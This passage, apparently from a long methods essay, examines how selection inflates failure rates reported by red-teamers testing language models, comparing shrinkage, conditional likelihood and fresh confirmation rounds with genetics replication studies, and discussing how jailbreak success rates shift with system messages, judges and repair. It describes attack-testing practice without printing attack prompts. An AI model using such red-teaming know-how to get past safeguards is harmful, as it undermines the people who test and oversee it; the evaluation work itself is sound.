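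The denominator is the sum of the binomial chances of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 failures at a true rate of p.

Geneticists use a version for normal errors, with the significance threshold in place of the 5. Forde and colleagues describe three estimates based on it. The first is the value of p that maximizes L(p). The second is the average of all possible values of p, weighted by L(p). *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* notes that this average is the posterior mean under a flat prior. The third is the midpoint of the first two.

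To find the maximum, set the derivative of log L(p) to zero. The equation simplifies to

k = E(X | X ≥ 5, p)

where X is the number of failures in a batch of 10. In words, the estimate is the true rate at which batches that pass have k failures on average.

For 7 failures, the solution is about 68%. A prompt with that rate passes the threshold 94% of the time, so there is little to correct. For 5 failures, the only solution is zero, because at any higher rate some passing batches have 6 or more failures, which raises their average above 5.

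| Failures in 10 | Measured rate | Maximum of L(p) | Average weighted by L(p) | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 27% | 30% |
| 6 | 60% | 50% | 46% | 35% |
| 7 | 70% | 68% | 61% | 40% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | 73% | 45% |

An estimate of zero is absurd for a prompt that failed five times. A prompt with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only once in about 41 million batches, but when it did, it would almost certainly have exactly five failures. The conditional likelihood is calculated given that the prompt passed, so extremely low rates fit a count of exactly five best. Shrinkage also accounts for how unlikely such a prompt was to pass.

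The two methods also make their largest corrections in different places. The conditional likelihood changes results near the threshold a lot and high results hardly at all. Shrinkage takes 20 points off a measured 50% and 30 points off a measured 70%, because very high rates are rare in the population. Fewer than one case in 3,000 has a true rate above 60%.

Shrinkage is right here because of how the example was constructed. The true rates average 32.5% over the 22 reported cases, while the value of p that maximizes L(p) averages 20% and the weighted average averages 36%. The weighted average is close overall only because its errors partly cancel: its estimates are too low at 5 failures and too high at 6 or more.

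The conditional estimate also depends heavily on the exact selection rule. If the red-teamer had reported only cases with at least 7 failures, the estimate for the same 7 failures in 10 would be zero instead of 68%. Shrinkage gives 40% under either rule. A red-teamer who publishes the ten worst prompts may have no fixed threshold to use in the formula. Forde and colleagues point out that the method ignores all other results, so it can correct for selection by threshold but not for ranking.

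Still, not needing the other prompts' results is an advantage when the records are incomplete or the prompt doesn't belong with the rest. Suppose an expert adds one carefully built jailbreak to 999 prompts from a generator. If the model fails on it 7 times in 10, there is little reason to lower the estimated failure rate to 40% just because the generator's prompts were mostly harmless.

### Reporting only the confirmation round

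Maximizing the conditional likelihood L(p) gives a biased estimate even for a fixed prompt. If a prompt with a true rate of 30% is run until a batch passes the selection rule, the measured rate averages 54% and the maximum of L(p) averages 17%. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, explain that no unbiased estimate of the top-ranking effect can be made from the discovery data alone.

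The stricter position is to use the discovery round only to choose cases and to report only results from the confirmation round. Forde and colleagues trace this view in genetics to Göring and colleagues, who concluded that accurate effect sizes require an independent sample.

Suppose a selected prompt has true rate p, and the red-teamer samples m new responses, Y of which are failures. The selection used only the old responses. Given p, the new ones are independent of it, so

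E(Y/m | p, selected) = mp/m = p

The failure rate measured on fresh runs of a prompt is an unbiased estimate of its true rate p, whatever the value of p. Measuring afresh doesn't require a population of cases, a record of the other cases or a threshold, and it works whether the red-teamer chose the prompt by rule, by rank or because the responses looked alarming. These are strong reasons to prefer it when someone outside the red team has to trust the figure.

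Fresh estimates are imprecise when the confirmation sample is small. With 3 failures in 10 confirmation samples, the estimate is 30%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 30%, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points with 10 samples and 4.6 with 100. Taking 100 samples per case is often practical because a confirmation round covers few cases. In the 1,000-case example, doing so for the 22 reported cases adds about 2,200 responses to the 10,000 already collected.

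Without a second round of testing, the red-teamer can split the discovery data, using one part to choose cases and the other to measure their failure rates. Forde and colleagues warn that splitting makes real effects harder to detect and the remaining estimates noisier.

### Using both rounds without bias

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, found that geneticists frequently pool the two rounds. Pooling reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. If a prompt with a true rate of 30% passes the 5-in-10 rule and then gets 10 more samples, its pooled rate averages 42%.

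Testing whether two rounds of data agree before pooling them gives little protection against selection bias. In *Correcting for bias in the selection and validation of informative diagnostic tests*, Robertson, Prevost and Bowden (2015) re-examined a questionnaire for finding people at higher risk of several diseases. Its developers had pooled two rounds after a test showed no significant difference between them. For breast cancer, the chosen question identified 73.1% of high-risk women in the first round and 63.6% in the second. The test would have found a significant difference only if the second figure had fallen below 36.3%.

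Red-teamers can use both rounds without bias by taking the confirmation estimate, which is unbiased, and averaging it over all the ways the two rounds could have produced the same total number of failures. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* gives the Rao-Blackwell theorem, which justifies this method. If a statistic contains all the information in the data about the unknown rate, averaging an unbiased estimate given that statistic keeps it unbiased and can't increase its variance. Here that statistic is the total number of failures.

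Suppose a prompt fails 5 times in 10 in discovery and 3 times in 10 in confirmation. The total is 8 failures in 20. If the prompt has the same failure rate in both rounds, every arrangement of those 8 failures among the 20 responses is equally likely, whatever the rate is. The number of arrangements with y failures in the confirmation round is

C(10, y) × C(10, 8 − y)

The selection rule excludes some of them. Discovery must have had at least 5 of the 8 failures, so confirmation can have had at most 3:

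| Confirmation failures | Discovery failures | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 45 |
| 1 | 7 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 6 | 9,450 |
| 3 | 5 | 30,240 |

The average number of confirmation failures over these 40,935 arrangements is

(1 × 1,200 + 2 × 9,450 + 3 × 30,240) / 40,935 = 2.71

so the estimate is 27%. Pooling gives 40% and confirmation alone gives 30%.

The discovery rate of 50% pulls the estimate below 30% because 5 failures was the lowest count that could pass. Given the total of 8 failures, confirmation could have had at most 3, and the estimate averages that count with the lower possibilities. If the prompt had failed 7 times in discovery and 3 in confirmation, the estimate would be 44%.

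The gain in precision is modest. At a true rate of 30%, the standard error falls from 14.5 points to about 13.2, so the 10 discovery samples add about as much precision as two extra confirmation samples would. Robertson and colleagues simulated choosing among two to four diagnostic tests and found mean squared errors 10% to 28% lower than with the second round alone. The pooled estimate usually had an even smaller mean squared error, despite its bias.

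Their version also handles ranking, by requiring that the chosen test beat the runner-up. For breast cancer, it gave 66.2%, compared with 68.8% from pooling. For the other three diseases it matched the pooled figure, because the winning questions had done so well that selection had no effect. They also note that no such best unbiased estimate exists if the researcher breaks ties at random. A red-teamer counting failures out of 10 would therefore need to fix an order for tied prompts in advance.

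Bowden and Wason (2012), in *Identifying combined design and analysis procedures in two-stage trials*, explain why the average should start from the second round. Starting from the first round gives an estimate that is unbiased over all trials, including those that stop early, but biased among those that continue, and a red-team report contains only the cases that continue.

In genetics, Bowden and Dudbridge use a version for normal errors that takes account of the variants ranked just above and below. They applied it to variants linked to type 1 diabetes and Crohn's disease:

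| Variant | Discovery odds ratio | Replication | Pooled | Conditionally unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ranked 1st | 1.37 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Diabetes, ranked 5th | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| Crohn's, ranked 1st | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| Crohn's, ranked 2nd | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |

The last estimate is higher than both measurements because the discovery result was less inflated than its rank would suggest. Most estimates are close to the replication figures. The method helps more when the replication sample is small compared with the discovery sample, as in the paper's simulation, which used 20,000 cases and 20,000 controls for discovery and 2,000 of each for replication.

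The basic formula treats the variants' errors as independent, although the same people supply the data for all of them. *Accounting for selection and correlation* extends the formula to correlated errors. Correlation is a smaller problem in red-teaming, where each prompt gets its own responses.

A much more serious problem is that the combined estimate assumes the same failure rate in both rounds. If the rates differ, the arrangements are no longer equally likely. Suppose a prompt fails 60% of the time, and the red-teamer confirms the failure mode with fresh prompts that fail 20% of the time. With 10 samples in each round, the combined estimate averages about 31%. The confirmation result alone still averages 20%, the correct rate for the fresh prompts. Combining the rounds therefore makes sense for retests of the same prompt on the same model, with the same settings and judge.

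### Held-out reporting for language models

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea of separating selection from measurement to prompt tuning on benchmarks, in a method called SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN).

SIREN freezes the shortlist of prompts produced by the search, then randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half. It uses one half to weight the prompts, giving better ones more weight, and the other half to score them. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the weighted scores. For a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the questions 2,000 times, which also captures the uncertainty about which prompts should get the most weight.

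It estimates the expected score, on new questions, of a rule that picks a prompt from the shortlist at random according to those weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used random search and the prompt-tuning software DSPy, each with four budgets. For each combination of subject and search method, they compared both the winner's score on the whole pool and SIREN's estimate against a reference value for SIREN's own rule.

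| Subject and search method | Winner's score minus reference | SIREN minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 points | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 points | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | −0.20 |

Differences of this size can change decisions. In 21 of 44 comparisons for mathematics with random search, the winner's score correctly showed whether tuning beat the default prompt. SIREN did so in 42.

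However, these comparisons make SIREN look better than it should, because they use the performance of its own rule as the reference. With the settings in these experiments, that rule gives a prompt that scores 40% only about 5% more weight than one that scores 35%, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. Any good prompt should score above it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target on fresh data. Over 176 combinations, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right answer about tuning in 165 of them. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from the methods' different targets. Little of it comes from the winner's curse, because with so many questions and a short shortlist, there was little inflation to remove.

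### What a fresh measurement can waste

Supporters of shrinkage can reply that a confirmation-only report throws away good data. Clinical trial statisticians make the same complaint. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* calls estimates from a single stage inefficient and "potentially unethical", because they discard patients' data, and advises against using them in practice. The ethical concern about patients does not apply to model responses, but discarding them can be expensive when each attempt is a long agentic task.

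In the worked example, the shrunken estimate of 30% for a prompt that failed 5 times in 10 has a typical error of 10 percentage points. A confirmation round needs 20 new samples of that prompt to be as accurate. With only 10, its typical error is 14 points. Applying shrinkage to both rounds of 10 together reduces the error to about 8 points. If the prompt fails 5 times in the first round and 3 times in the second, the combined estimate is (1 + 8)/(10 + 20), or 30%. These figures all assume that the red-teamer knows the population, but the confirmation estimate itself doesn't require that knowledge.

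Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, argue that even unadjusted selection data can be safe to reuse for some questions. Suppose a developer picks the best-scoring of several models, trains an update of it, and wants to know whether the update is better. The chosen model's old score is probably inflated, which makes the update look worse by comparison. Chen and Li prove that, under certain conditions, reusing the old answers doesn't raise the risk of approving an update that is no better. One condition is that the developer fixes the training recipe before seeing the selection scores.

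Reuse also saves money. With 256 new evaluations, the developer can compare the two models on 256 questions if it reuses one model's answers, but on only 128 if both models have to answer new questions. But the studies Chen and Li planned in advance didn't establish that reuse led to more accurate deployments than a fresh test with the same budget.

In red-teaming, luck in which prompts get reported can make an ineffective fix look effective. Suppose a developer tries to fix the 22 reported prompts and then compares their new failure rates with the discovery rates. Even if the fix does nothing, the average will fall from 55% to about 32.5%. To judge a fix, the developer needs new measurements of both the old model and the new one.

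Confirmation results are unbiased until someone uses them to decide what to publish, which can bring back the winner's curse. Suppose the red-teamer takes 10 new samples of each of the 22 prompts and publishes only those that again fail at least 5 times. About 5 prompts will qualify, and their confirmation rates will average 57%, although their true rates average 42%.

Mandel and Rinott, in *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints*, give the example of drug companies, which run many experiments but may publish only some. Selective publication may also occur in genetics. Palmer and Pe'er found that papers in higher-impact journals tended to report more successful replications than expected, which is consistent with publication bias. Bowden and Dudbridge's method doesn't correct for a second selection, and they rely on researchers reporting failed replications too.

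Shrinkage applied to both rounds can correct for the second selection if the assumed population of failure rates is right. A prompt with 5 failures in each round gets an estimate of 11/30, or 37%, whether or not it had to pass selection twice. A red-teamer who wants to rely on the confirmation round alone has to fix the list of prompts beforehand and publish every result, including those for prompts that no longer fail.

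## The case that an attack has no fixed success rate

Shrinkage, conditional likelihood and fresh measurement all assume that a prompt has a true failure rate, which luck obscured in the discovery round. The assumption is natural in genetics, because a variant has some average effect in the people under study, whichever laboratory measures it. Critics of the analogy argue that a red-team success rate is a property of the whole procedure: the prompt's exact wording, the model version, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the judge. If any of these changes between the discovery and confirmation rounds, the rate can fall for reasons other than luck.

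### One attack at 47% and 85%

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says a harm rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking and what they can do) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same, so Kaur denies that the rate is a property of the model.

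An attack's success rate can vary widely with the test setup. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one automated attack on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six setups that a careful researcher might have chosen. The success rate was 47% without a system message (standing instructions that come before the user's prompt) and between 71% and 85% with one. Changing only the template that formats the conversation raised the rate from 77% to 85%.

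An attack's success rate also depends on the defence. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studies attack texts that succeeded against some targets and failed against others. To make the comparison fair, it compares each attack with others that the same target received under the same defence. Attackers also use different categories of attack against different models and at different levels of difficulty, so *Gandalf the Red* (2025) adjusts for both before comparing the categories' success rates.

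### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a researcher can compare two attack success rates. They treat each measured rate as an estimate of an attack success probability. They define that probability by the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful requests that the test prompts represent, the conditions of the attack (such as what the attacker knows), and a rule for combining repeated attempts.

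A comparison of two attack success rates is sound if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each measured rate is a valid measurement of its probability.

The first condition fails when the two rates count different things. Some red-teaming papers compare a rate that counts a success if any of many attempts works with a rate based on single attempts. This is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a high temperature (a setting that makes responses more random). For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different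 judge.

The second condition fails when the prompts or the judge measure the wrong thing. The same earlier study reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues found one where complying would clearly have broken the policy, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly harmless.

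The choice of judge can even reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published test in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

The drop from an attack's discovery rate to its confirmation rate measures the winner's curse only if both rates estimate the same probability. They do when the same prompts are retested, but not when the attack is tried on fresh prompts.

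Shrinkage depends on how much the true success rates vary across requests as well as on their average, so a population fitted at one sampling temperature could give the wrong correction at another. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled each of 100 requests 49 times under each of 49 settings. The average single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rates of individual requests changed a lot. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally.

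### Modes, prompts, responses and judges

A nested model makes the objection more precise by giving each source of variation its own layer:

- **Failure modes differ.** The average rate μ of a mode varies around the overall average μ₀ with variance σ_M².
- **Prompts within a mode differ.** A prompt's own rate p varies around μ with variance σ_P².
- **Responses to a prompt differ.** The measured share x of failures in n responses varies around p with variance σ_R², which gets smaller as n grows.
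- **Judges differ on a response.** One may call it a failure when another doesn't, and a judge may contradict its own earlier verdict.

Suppose for now that the judge is perfect and all the distributions are normal. The best prediction of the prompt's own rate p is then the weighted average behind shrinkage, with σ_M² + σ_P² as the variance of the true rates:

μ₀ + (σ_M² + σ_P²) / (σ_M² + σ_P² + σ_R²) × (x − μ₀)

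The numerator of the fraction is the variation that p shares with x. The mode's average shares only σ_M² with x, so its prediction is

μ₀ + σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_P² + σ_R²) × (x − μ₀)

The second fraction is smaller whenever prompts within a mode differ in success rate. The measured rate of a prompt that stood out in discovery therefore regresses twice, first toward the prompt's own retest rate and then toward the average of its mode.

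In the 1,000-case example, suppose that half of the variance in the true rates comes from differences between modes and half from differences between prompts in the same mode. Using the two formulas as approximations, since failure rates aren't normally distributed, a prompt with a measured rate of 50% gives these predictions:

| Responses in discovery | Measured rate | Same prompt again | Fresh prompts, same mode |
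|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 46% | 28% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Sampling more responses removes the first fall but not the second, because the prompt really does fail more often than most others in its mode, which is part of why the red-teamer picked it. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers about 2+5=7 are all-or-nothing, so almost none of a fall on fresh wordings would be due to sampling luck.

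If a red-teamer in this example retests with fresh prompts and sees the rate drop from 50% to 20%, only 20 of the 30 points are luck. The other 10 come from changing the prompt, but the red-teamer could easily blame the winner's curse for the whole drop. The shrunken estimate of 30% would also look too high in that test, even though it is right for the original prompt.

The size of the second fall depends on how much of the variation lies between modes. Fresh prompts from the same mode would fail 30% of the time, like the original, if all the variation were between modes, and 10% of the time, the overall average, if none were. A discovery record with one prompt per mode isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because it has no two prompts from the same mode to compare.

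### What 100 responses are worth

To estimate a mode's average, a red-teamer needs several prompts, and repeated responses to one prompt are a poor substitute for more of them. Suppose the red-teamer writes m fresh prompts for a mode and samples n responses to each. Let V be the variance of a single outcome, and let r be the share of V that comes from differences between the prompts. This share is called the intraclass correlation. Averaging over m prompts divides the between-prompt part by m, and averaging over all the responses divides the rest by mn. The variance of the overall average is

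rV/m + (1 − r)V/(mn) = (V/mn) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With mn independent tests it would be V/mn. The responses are therefore worth

mn / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent tests. For 5 prompts with 20 responses each and r = 0.5, that is 100/10.5, or about 9.5. If the mode's average rate is 20%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, where someone who treated the 100 responses as independent would calculate 4.

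| Prompts | Responses to each | Worth in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 33.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 66.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

With 5 prompts and r = 0.5, no number of responses per prompt would provide more information than 10 independent tests. This reduction in effective sample size applies only to conclusions about the mode. For a single prompt's retest rate, each of its 20 responses counts as a full test.

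An r of 0.5 is not extreme. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs on a programming benchmark. At those values, the 5 prompts would give only as much information as 5 to 8 independent tests. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.56% to 33.70% of all variation in creative tasks to differences among the same model's responses to the same prompt. Neither range comes from red-teaming, where r within a failure mode could be quite different.

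The same quantity, r, calculated over all the tested cases, determines how far to shrink a measured rate when predicting a retest. The weight on the measured rate is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). In the 1,000-case example, r is 1/11, which gives a weight of one half with n = 10 responses. If r were 0.5, the weight would be 0.91, and a measured 50% would shrink only to 46%. When responses to the same prompt are that consistent, the first fall nearly disappears, and most of any drop on fresh prompts comes from the second.

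Published reports seldom give enough detail to calculate any of this. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can calculate a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not a rate per response.

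Kaur also warns against counting the steps of an adaptive attack as separate tests. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, basing each on the result of the last, has run one trial. A second independent trial requires starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

### Changing the judge

Judges are the fourth layer of the model. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much judges matter in Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a language model and reports success rates. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models across 25 attack categories. They scored the responses with both Garak's default evaluators, which mostly look for set words and patterns, and a judge based on the language model Grok-4.1.

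The two kinds of evaluator judged identical prompts and responses, but they disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, and in one of those they disagreed on 97%. Changing the evaluator could move a reported score by up to 33% in either direction.

To find out which evaluator was more often right, Erez and colleagues used a third model as a reference. In the 22 unstable categories, the default evaluators agreed with the reference 72% of the time and the Grok judge 89%, though the defaults did better in four of those categories. A majority vote of three judge models reached 88%, slightly below the best single judge. These figures depend on the accuracy of the reference model, which agreed with a human annotator, the study's first author, on 93% of 200 responses.

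Beyer and colleagues found similar differences in a much larger comparison, in which two popular judges scored more than five million responses. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The four models all derived from the same base model.

Automated judges look less reliable when checked against human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on more than 6,000 labelled responses from several attacks and models. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance on average. But the humans labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result therefore applies to doubtful cases, which are common among the top finds of a red-team search.

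### Asking the same judge ten times

A judge that sometimes changes its verdict adds noise, and asking it the same question repeatedly seems an obvious fix. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested this in *The Great Pretender* with four attacks, five open models and two judge models. They first counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the judge returned one harmful verdict, then required ten harmful verdicts in a row.

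The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response. The judge's randomness therefore caused the drop. The sizes are rough because, with only 10 prompts in the test set, one changed result could move a rate by 10 points.

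Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single-verdict rates are biased upward, but their appendix suggests that single-verdict and ten-verdict rates estimate different quantities. If a prompt gets a harmful verdict with probability p each time, one verdict per prompt estimates the average of p over the prompts, while requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row estimates the average of p^10.

Suppose the judge always flags half of the prompts and flags each of the others 50% of the time. With one verdict per prompt, the average success rate is 75%. If success requires ten flags out of ten, the rate is just over 50%, because a prompt with a 50% chance of being flagged gets ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. The winner's curse doesn't explain this drop of about 25 points, because no selection took place.

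The lower number isn't necessarily closer to the truth either. A judge that flags a truly harmful response 95% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only about 60% of the time, while a harmless response that the judge always misclassifies as harmful will be flagged all ten times.

Requiring repeated harmful verdicts was more useful during the search. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts instead of one, the final ten-verdict success rate rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Repeated verdicts can help pick consistent cases, but they don't measure how often those cases cause real harm.

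Repeated verdicts on the same item also give less information than the same number of independent verdicts. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models, ten on each item. The models judged whether an answer matched a reference answer, which is simpler than judging harm. On the part of the benchmark where half the answers were correct, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93. By the same formula as before, ten verdicts on one item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

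### Errors that survive every retest

A judge's steady errors are a bigger problem than its changes of mind. Let α be the true share of harmful responses. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags as harmful.

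Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A prompt with a true failure rate of 30% will have a measured rate of 34% on average, and a prompt that never fails will have a measured rate of 10%. Ten thousand retests would only make the 10% estimate more precise. Shrinkage doesn't help either, because it pulls estimates toward a population average measured by the same judge, so a true average of 10% would appear as 18%.

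If the red-teamer knows both error rates, they can reverse the formula to recover the true rate, which is (34% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 30%. Finding the error rates takes human labels, and the rates can differ between models and between attacks. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the judge by hand for each new attack or defence, for example on 100 responses.

Searching thousands of prompts for high scores makes the judge's consistent errors worse, because it selects prompts that the judge misgrades along with prompts that make the model fail. Suppose a prompt never causes a harmful response, but the judge marks its odd-looking answers as harmful 60% of the time. The prompt will rank near the top in the discovery round and in every confirmation round that uses the same judge.

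In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate for one model had the lowest once the judge's accuracy was measured against human labels. In *The Great Pretender*, by contrast, the attacks kept the same order whether an attack needed one verdict or ten to count as successful. A ranking can stay the same when an automated judge repeats its verdict, even if human labels would change it.

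Agreement between judges also doesn't rule out a shared error. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were nearly unanimous on several kinds of harmful request but consistently disagreed with the humans.

### Repairs that look like luck

If developers patch the reported failures before the confirmation round, the rates will fall for a reason unrelated to selection or measurement. Because the patches target the prompts the red-teamer selected, the drop looks just like the winner's curse. Genetic studies don't have this problem, since publishing a variant's effect doesn't weaken it.

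The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated attack testing that continued throughout the model's development. It identifies the developer's next focus as the areas where a persistent search still found successful attacks. The report doesn't track individual prompts, so it can't show how much of any fall in the attack success rate came from repairs.

Outside researchers may not know that a model has changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because their developers often update or withdraw them without notice.

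Suppose a model fails on a prompt in 5 of 10 tries in the discovery round and in 1 of 10 two months later. In the population from the 1,000-case example, about one in five prompts with that discovery result would produce at most one failure in the second round even if the model had not changed. A single drop like this is therefore weak evidence of a repair. If the old version is still available, sampling it again would distinguish a repair from chance. Otherwise, the confirmation rate describes the new model, and it may be impossible to tell how inflated the old rate was.

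### What fixing the procedure achieves

Defenders of shrinkage can accept nearly all of this and still keep their method. Once the red-teamer has fixed the prompt, model version, settings, number of attempts and judge, the judge would flag a definite share of responses in the long run, and shrinkage can estimate that share. The critics have shown that a report must state these conditions, but they haven't shown that there is no fixed rate under them.

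Responses can vary even under fixed conditions. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature zero. Repeated answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A prompt whose responses vary can still have a stable failure rate, as long as the probabilities of those responses stay the same.

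Genetic effects depend on conditions as well. Ancestry, age and environment can alter how strongly a variant is linked to a disease, and the variant in a study is often only a marker for another one nearby. The APOE ε4 variant, for example, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease more in people of European ancestry than in people of African ancestry. Geneticists still treat the effect as real, but they report it for a particular population and are careful about applying it elsewhere.

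Red-teamers can model variation they can't hold constant by giving each source its own variance in a hierarchical model. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) fitted such a model to safety ratings of 141 responses by a panel of three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Differences between responses in the same hazard category contributed 20.8%. Variation between repeats of the same call to the same judge contributed less than 0.5%.

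Messing's model predicted that using three judges with three wordings of the instructions each, instead of one judge and one wording, would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and eight repeats of every call would gain only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

A hierarchical model can't supply information that the data lack. It needs several prompts per mode to estimate how much prompts differ, and several judges to estimate how much judges differ. As Messing points out, checking whether the judges are right also requires outside evidence.

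The model version is the hardest layer to handle in this way. Messing treats models as fixed choices because evaluators don't usually want to generalise to a population of models. The variances fitted to one version therefore can't be used to predict the next version's failure rate, and red-teamers can learn that rate only by measuring it.

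## How the corrections fared against replication in genetics

Genetics is a good field for testing the corrections because a variant's effect doesn't depend on a judge or a sampling temperature, and geneticists routinely remeasure the same variants in thousands of new people. A correction that can't predict those new measurements is unlikely to do better on red-team results.

### Ten variants linked to psoriasis

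A 2009 study of the skin disease psoriasis compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 other people at 480,000 genetic variants. The researchers then remeasured ten promising variants in 5,000 patients and 5,000 others. In *The projack*, Zhou and Wright (2015) use the second results as a gold standard because they came from a larger sample and were not used to choose the variants.

| Nearest gene | Discovery result, in standard errors | Discovery odds ratio | Replication odds ratio | Fall in log odds ratio |
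|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA-B | 15.3 | 2.79 | 2.64 | 5% |
| UBLCP1 | 6.2 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 18% |
| ANXA6 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 14% |
| IL23R | 5.1 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 59% |
| IL13 | 4.5 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 24% |
| TNFAIP3 | 4.3 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 30% |
| STAT2 | 4.3 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 44% |
| TSC1 | 4.2 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 63% |
| SMARCA4 | 4.2 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 73% |
| IL1RN | 3.3 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 60% |

All ten odds ratios moved toward 1, the value that indicates no link. The last column uses logarithms because the errors are close to normal on that scale, where no link is zero.

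The strongest result, for HLA-B, lost only 5% in replication, partly because it was so large to begin with. The HLA-B and ANXA6 results both fell by about 0.8 standard errors, but HLA-B fell from 15.3 and ANXA6 from 5.2. Selection also had almost no effect on the HLA-B result, because a variant whose true effect is 14 or 15 standard errors will pass the threshold in practically every sample. The SMARCA4 variant needed luck to pass, since it measured 4.2 standard errors in discovery and its true effect, estimated from the replication, is about 1.2.

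A prompt that fails 20 times out of 20 can be an outlier like HLA-B if most other prompts almost never fail. The 1,000-case example contains almost no such outliers, which is why shrinkage lowered its highest results so much.

To correct the ten figures without new data, Zhou and Wright propose a method they call the projack. It splits a study's participants many times, ranks the variants on one part and measures them on the rest. If only the z-scores are available (each effect divided by its standard error), the method creates an artificial split. It adds random noise with variance 1/(K − 1) to each score z, giving z′, and ranks the variants by z′. It then takes

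Kz − (K − 1)z′

as the measurement. The errors in z′ and in this new quantity are uncorrelated, so luck in the ranking doesn't carry over into the measurement. K plays the part of the number of pieces in a real split, and Zhou and Wright suggest 5 to 10.

On the psoriasis data, the projack and an older resampling method both shrank the moderate effects somewhat too far. Conditional likelihood did fairly well with a threshold of p < 0.0005 but worse than no correction with the genome-wide threshold. The version tested sets the effect to zero for every variant that misses the threshold, and eight of the ten variants missed the genome-wide one. Without the replication results, a researcher could not have known which threshold to use.

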